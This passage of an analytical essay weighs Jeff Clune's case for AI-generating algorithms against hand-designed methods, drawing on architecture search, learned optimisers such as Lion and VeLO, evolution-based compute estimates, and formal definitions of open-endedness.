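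In July 2026 Sutton left the start-up Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". Oak Lab wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. This aim is compatible with his essay about massive computation, because an efficient method can also learn more from a given amount of compute. In a 2025 IBM interview, *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he described extra compute as useful but not the core of intelligence.

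The episode notes for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the new company, report Sutton's view that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that he and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake". According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s*, he said in June 2026 that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because its models imitate their training data and cannot evaluate their own outputs. AlphaProof, which he and Silver had praised a year earlier, suggests that an outside checker can evaluate the outputs instead.

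OaK is also far from finished. In a talk on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton admitted that nobody can build the design yet and said general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years. Silver has founded a company too, and its investor Sequoia Capital says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Both men now have money at stake in the claim that learning from experience will beat learning from human text. That claim could be true even if AI-GAs are the wrong route, since people could design every part of an agent that learns only from experience.

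### Did searched architectures displace hand-designed ones?

Clune wrote in 2019 that we can "reasonably assume" that searching for architectures will replace designing them by hand in the coming years and decades. Such searches had already produced impressive results. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) trained one network to propose designs for others. They trained each proposed design on CIFAR-10 photographs and used its accuracy to reward the network that proposed it. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. The best design misclassified 3.65% of test photographs, slightly fewer than the best hand-designed network of a similar kind. Clune also reported that an architecture found by search then held the record on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs.

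In 2020 a general architecture that people had designed for translating text, the transformer, caught up with one that a search had tuned for images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut each photograph into small squares and fed them to a transformer. After pretraining on about 300 million labelled images, it classified 88.55% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This was about level with the best result from the EfficientNet family, whose basic design came from a search, and the transformer needed roughly a fifth of the pretraining compute.

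Researchers also used automated search to improve the transformer. In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) started an evolutionary search from the original design and found a model that matched the quality of a large transformer on English-to-German translation with 37.6% fewer parameters. In *Primer*, So and colleagues (2021) searched over small programs and reported that, at 1.9 billion parameters, their model needed about a third of the usual training compute to reach the same performance. Most of the gain came from two simple changes, one of which was to square the output of a standard activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input.

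Most developers did not switch, though all would have had a strong reason to if that saving had held up everywhere. Narang and colleagues (2021) gave one likely reason in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tested many published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not improve performance meaningfully. This is a problem for both hand-made and searched changes, but it is more serious for an outer loop, which relies on small-scale results thousands of times.

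Some components found by search are still used in hand-designed models. In 2017, Google researchers used search to find an activation function called Swish, which multiplies its input by a smoothed on-off switch. Many language models, including Meta's Llama, use a layer based on it. But other researchers had already designed essentially the same formula by hand. Search has been more successful with vision networks for phones, which are small enough for designers to train many candidates at full size.

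The search methods also depend heavily on human design choices. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking designs at random was competitive with several leading search methods. If random picks do nearly as well, much of the credit belongs to whoever decided which designs the search could consider. On the public record, architecture search has supplied useful parts but has not displaced the transformer. Clune allowed decades, so it is too early to call his prediction false, but there has been less progress in seven years than the results of 2019 suggested.

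### Learned optimisers and discovered rules

An optimiser is the formula that turns an error into a change in each weight. The most common one for language models has long been Adam, or a close variant of it. Adam was designed by hand in 2014 and keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. (A weight's gradient is the direction and rate at which the error changes as that weight changes.)

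Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the formula with a neural network that takes in the gradients and information about training progress, and outputs the change to each weight. They trained it by having it optimise many kinds of small models and adjusting it so that those models learned faster. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. On about half of 83 test tasks, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. They warned that it did less well on models and training runs much larger than those it was trained on.

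Rezk and colleagues (2023) then tested VeLO independently on a standard set of benchmark tasks in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* VeLO was not faster than competing optimisers at reducing the training error and did not reliably reach better solutions. It also had a setting that people needed to tune for each problem, although one of its main attractions was supposed to be that it needed no tuning. The two studies used different tasks and baselines, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The independent test matters more for Clune's argument, because a learned rule has to work on problems its designers did not choose.

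Another way to search is over formulas that people can read. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, represented optimisers as short programs and started an evolutionary search from a version of Adam. The search tested its candidates on small models, and Chen and colleagues then simplified the winner and called it Lion. For a weight *w* with gradient *g* and a stored average *m*, each step does the following:

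- *c* = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
- *w* becomes *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)
- *m* becomes β₂*m* + (1 − β₂)*g*

η is the step size, λ slowly shrinks the weights, and β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. The update is unusual because its sign function keeps only the direction of *c*. If *c* is 0.001 for one weight and 10 for another, both weights move by the same distance η, apart from the shrinking. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one average for each weight instead of two. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to two percentage points for transformers on ImageNet, and savings of up to four-fifths of the pretraining compute on one large image dataset. On language modelling, Lion performed similarly to Adam or somewhat better.

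Lion is a real discovery, but hand-designed optimisers have improved as well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared Lion and other new optimisers with a carefully tuned version of Adam. The fastest ones treated a layer's weights together as a matrix, whereas Lion treats each weight separately. Their speed advantage over Adam shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. One of these fast optimisers, Muon, is a serious rival to Adam that was designed by people. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to pretrain Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

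The best result for Clune's side concerns reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which appeared in *Nature*, let a machine find the rule by which game-playing agents learn. Silver was one of the authors. The experiment had two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a population of agents played 57 Atari video games. Each agent chose actions and also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified.
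2. A second network, the meta-network, looked at what an agent had done, predicted and received as reward. It then set targets for the agent's future actions and predictions.
3. Each agent adjusted its weights to get closer to those targets.
4. In the outer loop, the program measured how much reward the agents then earned and adjusted the meta-network to increase it.

The discovery run used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on the Atari benchmark, including the one used by MuZero, a strong hand-designed agent from DeepMind. The search had used those same games, so the more important test was on unseen games. The rule also outperformed several leading hand-designed methods on these, for example on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. When Oh and colleagues ran the discovery process on a larger and more varied set of environments, the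 resulting rule got better at unfamiliar tasks, as we would expect if the AI-GA argument is right.

People still chose the games, designed the agents' networks and decided that the rule would work by setting targets. They also included a conventional estimate of future reward alongside the predictions that the machine could define itself. But the machine found the core of the learning rule, which researchers had worked on by hand for decades. This is good evidence that machines can learn learning algorithms as well as features, at least where each attempt takes little compute. Training an Atari agent takes far less compute than training a frontier language model, and the published tests don't show whether a rule found this way would help to train such a model.

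The evidence that learned methods will replace hand-designed ones is therefore mixed. Automated search has found better learning rules for game-playing agents and a useful optimiser, but people still choose the architecture and most of the learning rule for large language models. Much of this difference is due to the compute each trial takes. A newer form of search, in which language models propose changes to training code, might need fewer trials because a model trained on the research literature doesn't have to propose changes at random.

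### Learning from context

Defenders of scaling have a good reply to Clune's second pillar. Pretrained models already learn from examples in a prompt, though nobody searched for that ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported it. When a prompt defines several invented words and then asks for a sentence that uses one of them, the model can often write it without any change to its weights. The largest GPT-3 model solved 76.9% of two-digit addition problems without examples and 100% with examples in the prompt. Smaller models benefited much less from examples.

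Brown and colleagues called this meta-learning, with gradient descent during pretraining as the outer loop and the model's use of the examples in its prompt as the inner loop. This closely resembles the recurrent networks of Clune's second pillar, but his outer loop was supposed to reward fast learning, while GPT-3's rewarded only text prediction. Learning from examples presumably emerged because it helps with prediction, since a document may introduce a new name or notation on its first page and then use it for the next fifty.

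The inner loop may even resemble gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) showed that one simplified transformer layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Small models trained on simple regression problems behaved much like this construction. It is much less clear whether large language models do the same with ordinary text.

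If scale produces the second pillar without a separate search for learning rules, that search looks less urgent, and the case for AI-GAs being the faster route is weaker. One answer is that scale was not the only cause. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences of labelled characters and varied the statistics of the data. Learning from context emerged when items came in bursts and when there were many rare kinds of item, as in natural language. It appeared in transformers but not in the recurrent networks they tested. So the ability depended on an architecture people had chosen and on properties that human text happens to have. Someone who wanted the best possible learner might do better to look for those conditions deliberately.

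When Patel suggested that models already adapt within a context, Sutton replied that unexpected events do not surprise them or cause them to change. Patel later described how much a new employee has to learn, such as what each client likes and how the company works. Sutton said that a language model has to keep such information in its context, whereas a continual learner would put it into its weights. A context has limited room, and whatever leaves it is lost unless another system stores and retrieves it. But training the weights on something new often damages what the network learned before, a well-known problem that Sutton also raised. He and Javed think they can solve it, but they have yet to demonstrate this in a model as large as the one they want to build.

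Clune cannot use Sutton's objection in the same way, since he counted networks with fixed weights as examples of learned learning. He could instead point out that when developers want a model to become much better at programming, they change its weights with a reinforcement learning algorithm that people wrote, rather than rely on more examples in its prompt. As long as that is necessary, the learning rule that emerged from pretraining supplements the hand-designed one without replacing it.

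## The argument from biological evolution

Clune had another reason to expect AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) to work, which is that Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind, although it has no foresight and no goal. Clune called this an "existence proof". He accepted that evolution had involved "unfathomable amounts of computation", so he added a prediction that researchers will work out which features of evolution mattered, reproduce only those, and save orders of magnitude of compute. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) In full, the argument runs:

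1. Evolution, a simple process, produced human intelligence.
2. A computer could in principle carry out the same kind of process.
3. So an algorithm that produces general intelligence is possible.
4. Researchers can reproduce the parts of evolution that mattered at a tiny fraction of its cost.
5. That fraction will become affordable before any other route reaches general AI.
6. So an AI-GA will get there first.

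Few people who think the mind is a physical process would dispute that such an algorithm is possible, but that doesn't favour AI-GAs over hand design. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two arguments from evolution. The first is that the problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines when he noted that birds, bats and insects flew before people did. The second is that sufficiently fast computers could rerun the evolutionary search itself. Moravec's comparison supports hand design at least as well as AI-GAs, since engineers designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them. To favour his own route, Clune needs something like the second argument, and whether the rerun is feasible depends on how much computation it would take.

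### What evolution cost

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, was the computation performed in all animal brains since the first neurons. In a passage quoted by Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, she multiplied three rough guesses:

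- Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds (hundreds of millions of years).
- About 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any one time.
- Each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like a nematode, a tiny worm.

The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The typical animal in this calculation is a worm, because worms are so numerous. Cotra estimated that today's nematodes together perform about as much computation as seven billion human brains, and humans did not exist for most of the period. She gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

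Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years and calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to simulate them all within a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail the simulation of a neuron requires. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's estimate falls within this range, but almost any estimate would. (The neuron models they list seem to imply a lower end about a thousand times higher, which would put Cotra's figure just below the range.)

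Sempere thinks 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low because it leaves out the environment. Rerunning AlphaGo's training, for example, means keeping track of the Go board as well as the network. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, fifty million times what Cotra allowed for a worm's brain. The extra computation would be trivial if all the animals shared one such world, but the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP if each had its own. Nobody knows how rich a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it, so the size of this correction is uncertain.

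*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, an unpolished draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects other estimates, including 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. Ege Erdil got 10⁴⁵ by converting the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation at the highest efficiency physics allows. When Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain or body instead, they got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰. Their results are close to Cotra's, but both methods rely on an uncertain conversion of brain activity into FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mistakenly gives Erdil's figure of 10⁴⁵ as Cotra's anchor.

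There are also good reasons to think 10⁴¹ is far too high. Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so cleverer animals are often at a disadvantage. Much of the selection on Earth concerned other things, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Lethal mutations also keep recurring. A programmer could avoid all these inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", but they had no basis for choosing between these numbers.

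They also suggested that engineers could select for intelligence directly, with a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests. This is the target-task approach, which Clune expected to fail for a goal as distant as general AI. If he is right, some of evolution's apparent waste was necessary, and an AI-GA cannot make one of the largest potential reductions in computation.

Clune's own attempts to abstract evolution keep the variety it produces but leave out biological details such as food, predators and cells. For instance, a search for robot bodies can store the fastest robot in each category, such as tall and thin or short and heavy, and let a design from one category replace the one stored in another if it does better there. This imitates competition between species in different habitats. Such searches have solved difficult problems in robotics and video games, but Clune did not estimate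 how much of evolution's computation they would avoid.

### How long the gap would take to close

Suppose that the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this grows fivefold a year. That is a little faster than the 4.2-fold annual growth since 2010 that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites from the research group Epoch AI. The evolution anchor is larger than this run by a factor of

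10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴.

At fivefold annual growth, the number of years needed is log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log 5, or about 20. The table shows how this changes if abstraction saves compute. Its cost estimates for the final run are based on the assumptions that today's run costs $300 million and that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom gave. The last column shows the wait if spending stayed flat and only hardware improved.

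| Orders of magnitude saved | Remaining gap | Years at fivefold growth | Cost of the final run | Years at constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 | Over 400,000 times the world's annual output | 96 |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 16 | About 2,000 times the world's annual output | 76 |
| 6 | 2 × 10⁸ | 12 | About 9 times the world's annual output | 56 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁴ | 6 | About $700 billion | 29 |

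The twenty-year estimate is therefore misleading. Fivefold growth depends mostly on rising budgets, which would run out long before the gap closed. Reducing the compute required by three or six orders of magnitude brings the projected date closer but doesn't make the run affordable. With a reduction of ten orders of magnitude, the run would be extremely expensive but no longer absurd. If 10⁴¹ is roughly right, the abstraction that Clune predicts will "shave orders of magnitude" off the compute required would have to remove about ten of them for an AI-GA to be affordable within a decade.

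To be the faster route, an AI-GA must beat the alternatives as well as be affordable. Cotra's forecast included three anchors based on training one large neural network by familiar methods, with median requirements between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. According to CeSIA, she gave these anchors 65% of the weight. On her numbers, an AI-GA would have to save between three and ten orders of magnitude of compute to match the compute used by ordinary training.

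Developments since Cotra's forecast also favour scaled hand-designed training. Astral Codex Ten now considers her median date, in the 2050s, too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year and they actually became about three times as efficient. Compute also grew 3.6 times a year, so effective compute grew 10.7 times a year. If AI-GAs benefited equally, the full gap would close in about 14 years instead of 20. However, the efficiency gains were measured on conventionally trained models, so they bring forward the date for those models at least as much.

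### Would evolution succeed a second time?

All these estimates assume that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that our own existence can't establish this. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Similarly, you can't learn the odds of winning a lottery by interviewing only the winners.

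This objection doesn't affect the existence proof, since evolution succeeded at least once, but it could greatly increase the computation needed for a rerun. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on a fraction *p* of planets like ours, a faithful simulation would need about 1/*p* attempts on average, or 10⁴¹/*p* FLOP in total. If *p* is one in a million, that is 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to six orders of magnitude for this reason.

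How much we can learn from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should each reason as if we were a random member of all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves on one is no evidence of how likely that was. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers, so on this view we can be almost certain that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom accepted that some people will object to settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence, so they also looked for evidence that holds up under self-sampling alone.

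Convergent evolution, where the same ability evolves separately in different lineages, provides some evidence of how hard it is to evolve intelligence. Any intelligent observer must find intelligence in its own lineage, however unlikely it was to evolve, so other lineages are better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also clever. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck.

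The evidence is only partial. Octopus and crow brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same worm-like ancestor, and neurons may have been a fluke. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so. In slides on the same topic, Shulman listed three possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily from that ancestor, a hard step separates crows or chimpanzees from us, or the ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

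The timing of evolution makes it unlikely that intelligence required dozens of very improbable steps, though it may have required a few. If it required a long series of them, the few planets that completed the series would usually do so near the end of their habitable period, but the Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets where intelligence evolved would complete them as early as ours did. The same model implies that at most one such step has occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of the chimpanzees.

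An improbable step in evolution matters for building AI only if the search for AI has to repeat it. If artificial neurons capture what is important about real ones, researchers can skip the origin of cells and neurons, however improbable it was. A hard step between chimpanzees and humans would be more worrying, because simulating neurons would not bypass it and neither convergent evolution nor timing rules it out.

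### Starting from a pretrained model

The natural reply is that a modern search can start from a pretrained model, which already uses language and can write programs, rather than from something as simple as a worm. Clune's later proposal starts this way.

Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. As a rough calculation, if ten million people with modern brains had lived throughout the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in Cotra's estimate, their brains would have performed about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Skipping everything before the split would therefore reduce the computation by nearly five orders of magnitude, but what remained would still be four billion times the size of the training run in the example. For the search to be feasible, the pretrained model's head start would also have to replace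 most of the evolution after the split, or abstraction would have to provide the rest of the reduction.

It is unclear whether pretraining replaces the right part of evolution's work. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* distinguishes finding a brain's initial structure and way of learning from the learning done during a lifetime. Evolution did the first, producing a newborn child that knows very little but can learn a great deal from few examples. A pretrained model is in some ways the reverse, since it knows far more than any person but needed an enormous amount of text to learn it. Its ability to learn from examples in a prompt suggests that pretraining has also done some of evolution's work. But if general AI still requires a better learner, pretraining leaves much of the difficult work undone, because it mostly supplies knowledge.

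The head start is also hard to keep in a search for new architectures, because a pretrained model's weights are useful only in the architecture they were trained in, or one very like it. If the outer loop produces a very different architecture, pretraining usually has to be repeated before anyone can tell whether the change helped. A search that keeps the head start will therefore mostly leave the architecture alone and vary the training tasks, the tools or the later stages of training. That could still be very useful, but it gives up much of what Clune originally wanted the algorithm to learn.

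The reply reduces the computation the proposal needs but weakens its connection to the existence proof, because evolution had no library of human writing to learn from. The closest precedent for the hybrid is probably human culture, in which each generation learns from what earlier ones recorded and adds to it. But the people who built that culture were already generally intelligent, so this precedent doesn't show that a search can supply whatever a pretrained model still lacks.

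Pretrained models are better evidence about how hard general AI is to build. The selection effect does not apply to them, because we would still be here to notice if they had failed. But their success supports scaling present methods at least as much as it supports AI-GAs. Each improvement in the starting model also leaves less for the search to do. The hybrid could still be the fastest route, but biological evolution provides no evidence either way.

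## How open-endedness is defined

Biological evolution is also the standard example of an open-ended process, since it has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers have found it much harder to agree on what makes a process open-ended. Without a definition, nobody can settle whether a Go program or a language model is open-ended, so Hughes and colleagues defined the term with a pair of inequalities.

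### Novelty and learnability

A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact can be any output, such as an aircraft design, an academic paper or a version of a game-playing program. An observer O sees the artifacts in order and, after the first *t*, has a statistical model X̂ₜ that predicts any later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures the error in that prediction, so ℓ(10, 50) is the error in predicting artifact 50 after seeing the first ten. E[ ] is the average over chance events in the system, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of it.

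From this observer's perspective, the system is open-ended if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The novelty condition means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, every future artifact would eventually be followed by one that was harder to predict. The learnability condition means that seeing more of the history always makes later artifacts easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper the student reads makes the later ones less surprising.

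The simplest loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The numbers rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer can learn how often each shade of grey appears, but the next frame is as hard to predict as one a thousand frames later, so the rows of the table are flat. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels provide no information about the next one, so the columns stop falling and the learnability condition fails.

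The learnability condition is very strict, because every artifact must help predict every later one. The laboratory would not be open-ended if it published even one page-number correction that taught the student nothing about its later work. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and expect several useful variants of their definition.

### A coin that passes the test

The definition also lets in systems that nobody would call inventive. Suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly and move a counter one step to the right for heads and one step to the left for tails. The artifacts are the counter's positions, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. Since future steps are equally likely to go either way, the best prediction of X_T at time *t* is the current position, X_t. The error is then the sum of the steps still to come:

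X_T − X_t = s_{t+1} + s_{t+2} + … + s_T

Squaring the sum gives the square of each step, which is always 1, plus products of different steps, which average zero because the tosses are independent. There are *T* − *t* steps, so

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*.

These are exactly the numbers in the table. The counter's random walk therefore meets both conditions, and the definition classes it as open-ended forever.

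Some of the variant definitions that Hughes and colleagues suggest in their appendices bear on the problem, although they do not discuss random walks. One defines open-endedness in terms of compression, so that novelty means later artifacts take more bits to describe, and learnability means a longer history shortens the description. The random walk satisfies this version too, on average, because describing the counter's final position takes about one more bit each time the number of remaining tosses quadruples.

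Another variant drops the average from the learnability condition and requires only that more history rarely make a prediction worse. This would exclude the walk, because seeing one more toss worsens the observer's prediction of where the counter will be a hundred tosses later about 46% of the time. But it would probably exclude real laboratories as well, because seeing one more paper can easily worsen a prediction of what the laboratory will publish ten years later.

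The most promising suggestion is to subtract aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the loss that no amount of learning could remove. Hughes and colleagues offer this only as a practical aid, because they think averaging already removes such uncertainty in principle. But the walk's average squared error is *T* − *t*, not zero. All of this loss comes from tosses that haven't happened yet, so subtracting it leaves zero everywhere, and the walk then fails both conditions.

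However, this works only if the observer already knows that the coin is fair. Suppose the observer has to estimate the coin's bias from the *t* tosses so far. The estimate of the average step has a variance of 1/*t*, and any error in it builds up over the *T* − *t* steps ahead. After subtraction, the remaining loss is

(*T* − *t*)² / *t*.

After ten tosses, this is 10 for position 20 and 40 for position 30, so novelty holds. For position 20, it falls to about 1.7 after fifteen tosses, so learnability also holds and the walk passes again.

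A defender of the definition can reply that the observer chose the wrong loss. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left interestingness out of their formulas because they think the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer decides are useful to learn about. A research student, for example, studies a paper's method and ignores its font. Similarly, an observer who cared about the rule that moves the counter rather than the counter's position would soon learn the rule and then see nothing new.

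The reply is consistent, but it moves the hardest part of the problem from the definition to the choice of loss. The observer can't adjust the loss after seeing the walk, because Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix it without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts and invent more interesting ones. A suitable loss would therefore have to accept good research and reject coin tosses without being designed for either, and Hughes and colleagues do not provide one.

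### Surprise with a ceiling

The novelty condition requires the loss to keep rising but does not specify by how much. For example, suppose ℓ(*t*, *T*) = 1 − (1/2)^(*T* − *t*). The loss is 0.5 one step ahead, 0.75 two steps ahead and 0.875 three steps ahead, and it never reaches 1. It rises with *T* and falls as *t* grows, so both conditions hold. The temperature of a room can behave this way if draughts push it away from 20 degrees at random and a thermostat keeps pulling it back. Forecasts get worse further ahead, but their error never grows much larger than the room's normal variation.

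We could require the loss to eventually exceed any limit. Requiring each increase to be larger than some fixed minimum would have the same effect, since enough increases would exceed any limit. The thermostat would then no longer count as open-ended, but the coin still would. Go programs might not, because in one of the Go examples from Hughes and colleagues the observer predicts a win rate, which always lies between 0 and 1.

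Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, measure useful information instead of surprise. They object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their definition covers bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as which slot machine to play, and sees only the reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that much on average:

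B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ.

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, I for the information the choice of action carries about them, and inf for the smallest value or limit. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to time.

An environment with eight slot machines is not open-ended, however much the best machine pays, because three bits are enough to specify that machine. Betting on coin tosses is also not open-ended, for the same reason. Even infinitely many machines with independent payouts don't make an environment open-ended, because the useful information grows only with the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy then describe an open-ended environment with an endless row of switches, each of which adds an unknown amount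 to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six increases the reward. To earn more, the agent must keep finding these helpful switches, and there are always more to find.

They also prove that a version of this environment remains open-ended when the average reward can never exceed 1. An environment can therefore be open-ended with a limited reward, as long as each further gain requires new information. This definition handles the limit better than the 2024 definition, but someone has to specify the reward in advance, which many researchers in the field hoped to avoid. It also does not yet cover environments that change over time or in response to the agent's actions.

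### Who is watching, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. An aerospace engineering student could learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand every design but find none of them new.

In Hughes and colleagues' main example, AlphaGo, the artifacts are the versions of the program produced during training. People who study its surprising moves beat it more often, but further training produced versions that could beat even a player who had learned from the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues make this argument informally, without measuring the losses. They also stress that AlphaGo is narrow.

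Whether such programs count as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaZero. An average player would find it novel early in training but would eventually be unable to learn from its style, and it would then no longer be open-ended for that player. A program can also count as open-ended without exploring its game thoroughly. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

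Hughes and colleagues point out that once we fix the observer, we can prove theorems about a system and run experiments on it, so open-endedness need not be a matter of taste even though it depends on the observer. They treat humans as the most important observers because they want AI to produce things that people value.

They also let the observer set a time horizon τ and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to τ. No system could meet this definition literally, because the last artifact before the horizon has no successor that could be more surprising. The sensible reading is that novelty should not level off before the horizon. On this reading, AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, is open-ended for about a month. An observer would see new abilities throughout that month of training, but novelty then begins to plateau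 because the tasks are not rich enough and the network is not large enough. POET, which generates obstacle courses, would similarly stop producing novelty once its agents could cross every terrain it can describe.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data is not open-ended. If the model could learn the distribution of its data, so could an observer, who would then have nothing new to learn from the model's outputs, as with television static. But this argument applies only to an observer who can model the whole training set, and no human can. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model may seem open-ended to people if its subject is broad enough. Ever more complex Wikipedia articles would also seem open-ended to a reader until the reader's memory filled up. The conclusion that the model is not open-ended therefore depends on an observer much more capable than humans,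 whose judgement Hughes and colleagues consider most important.

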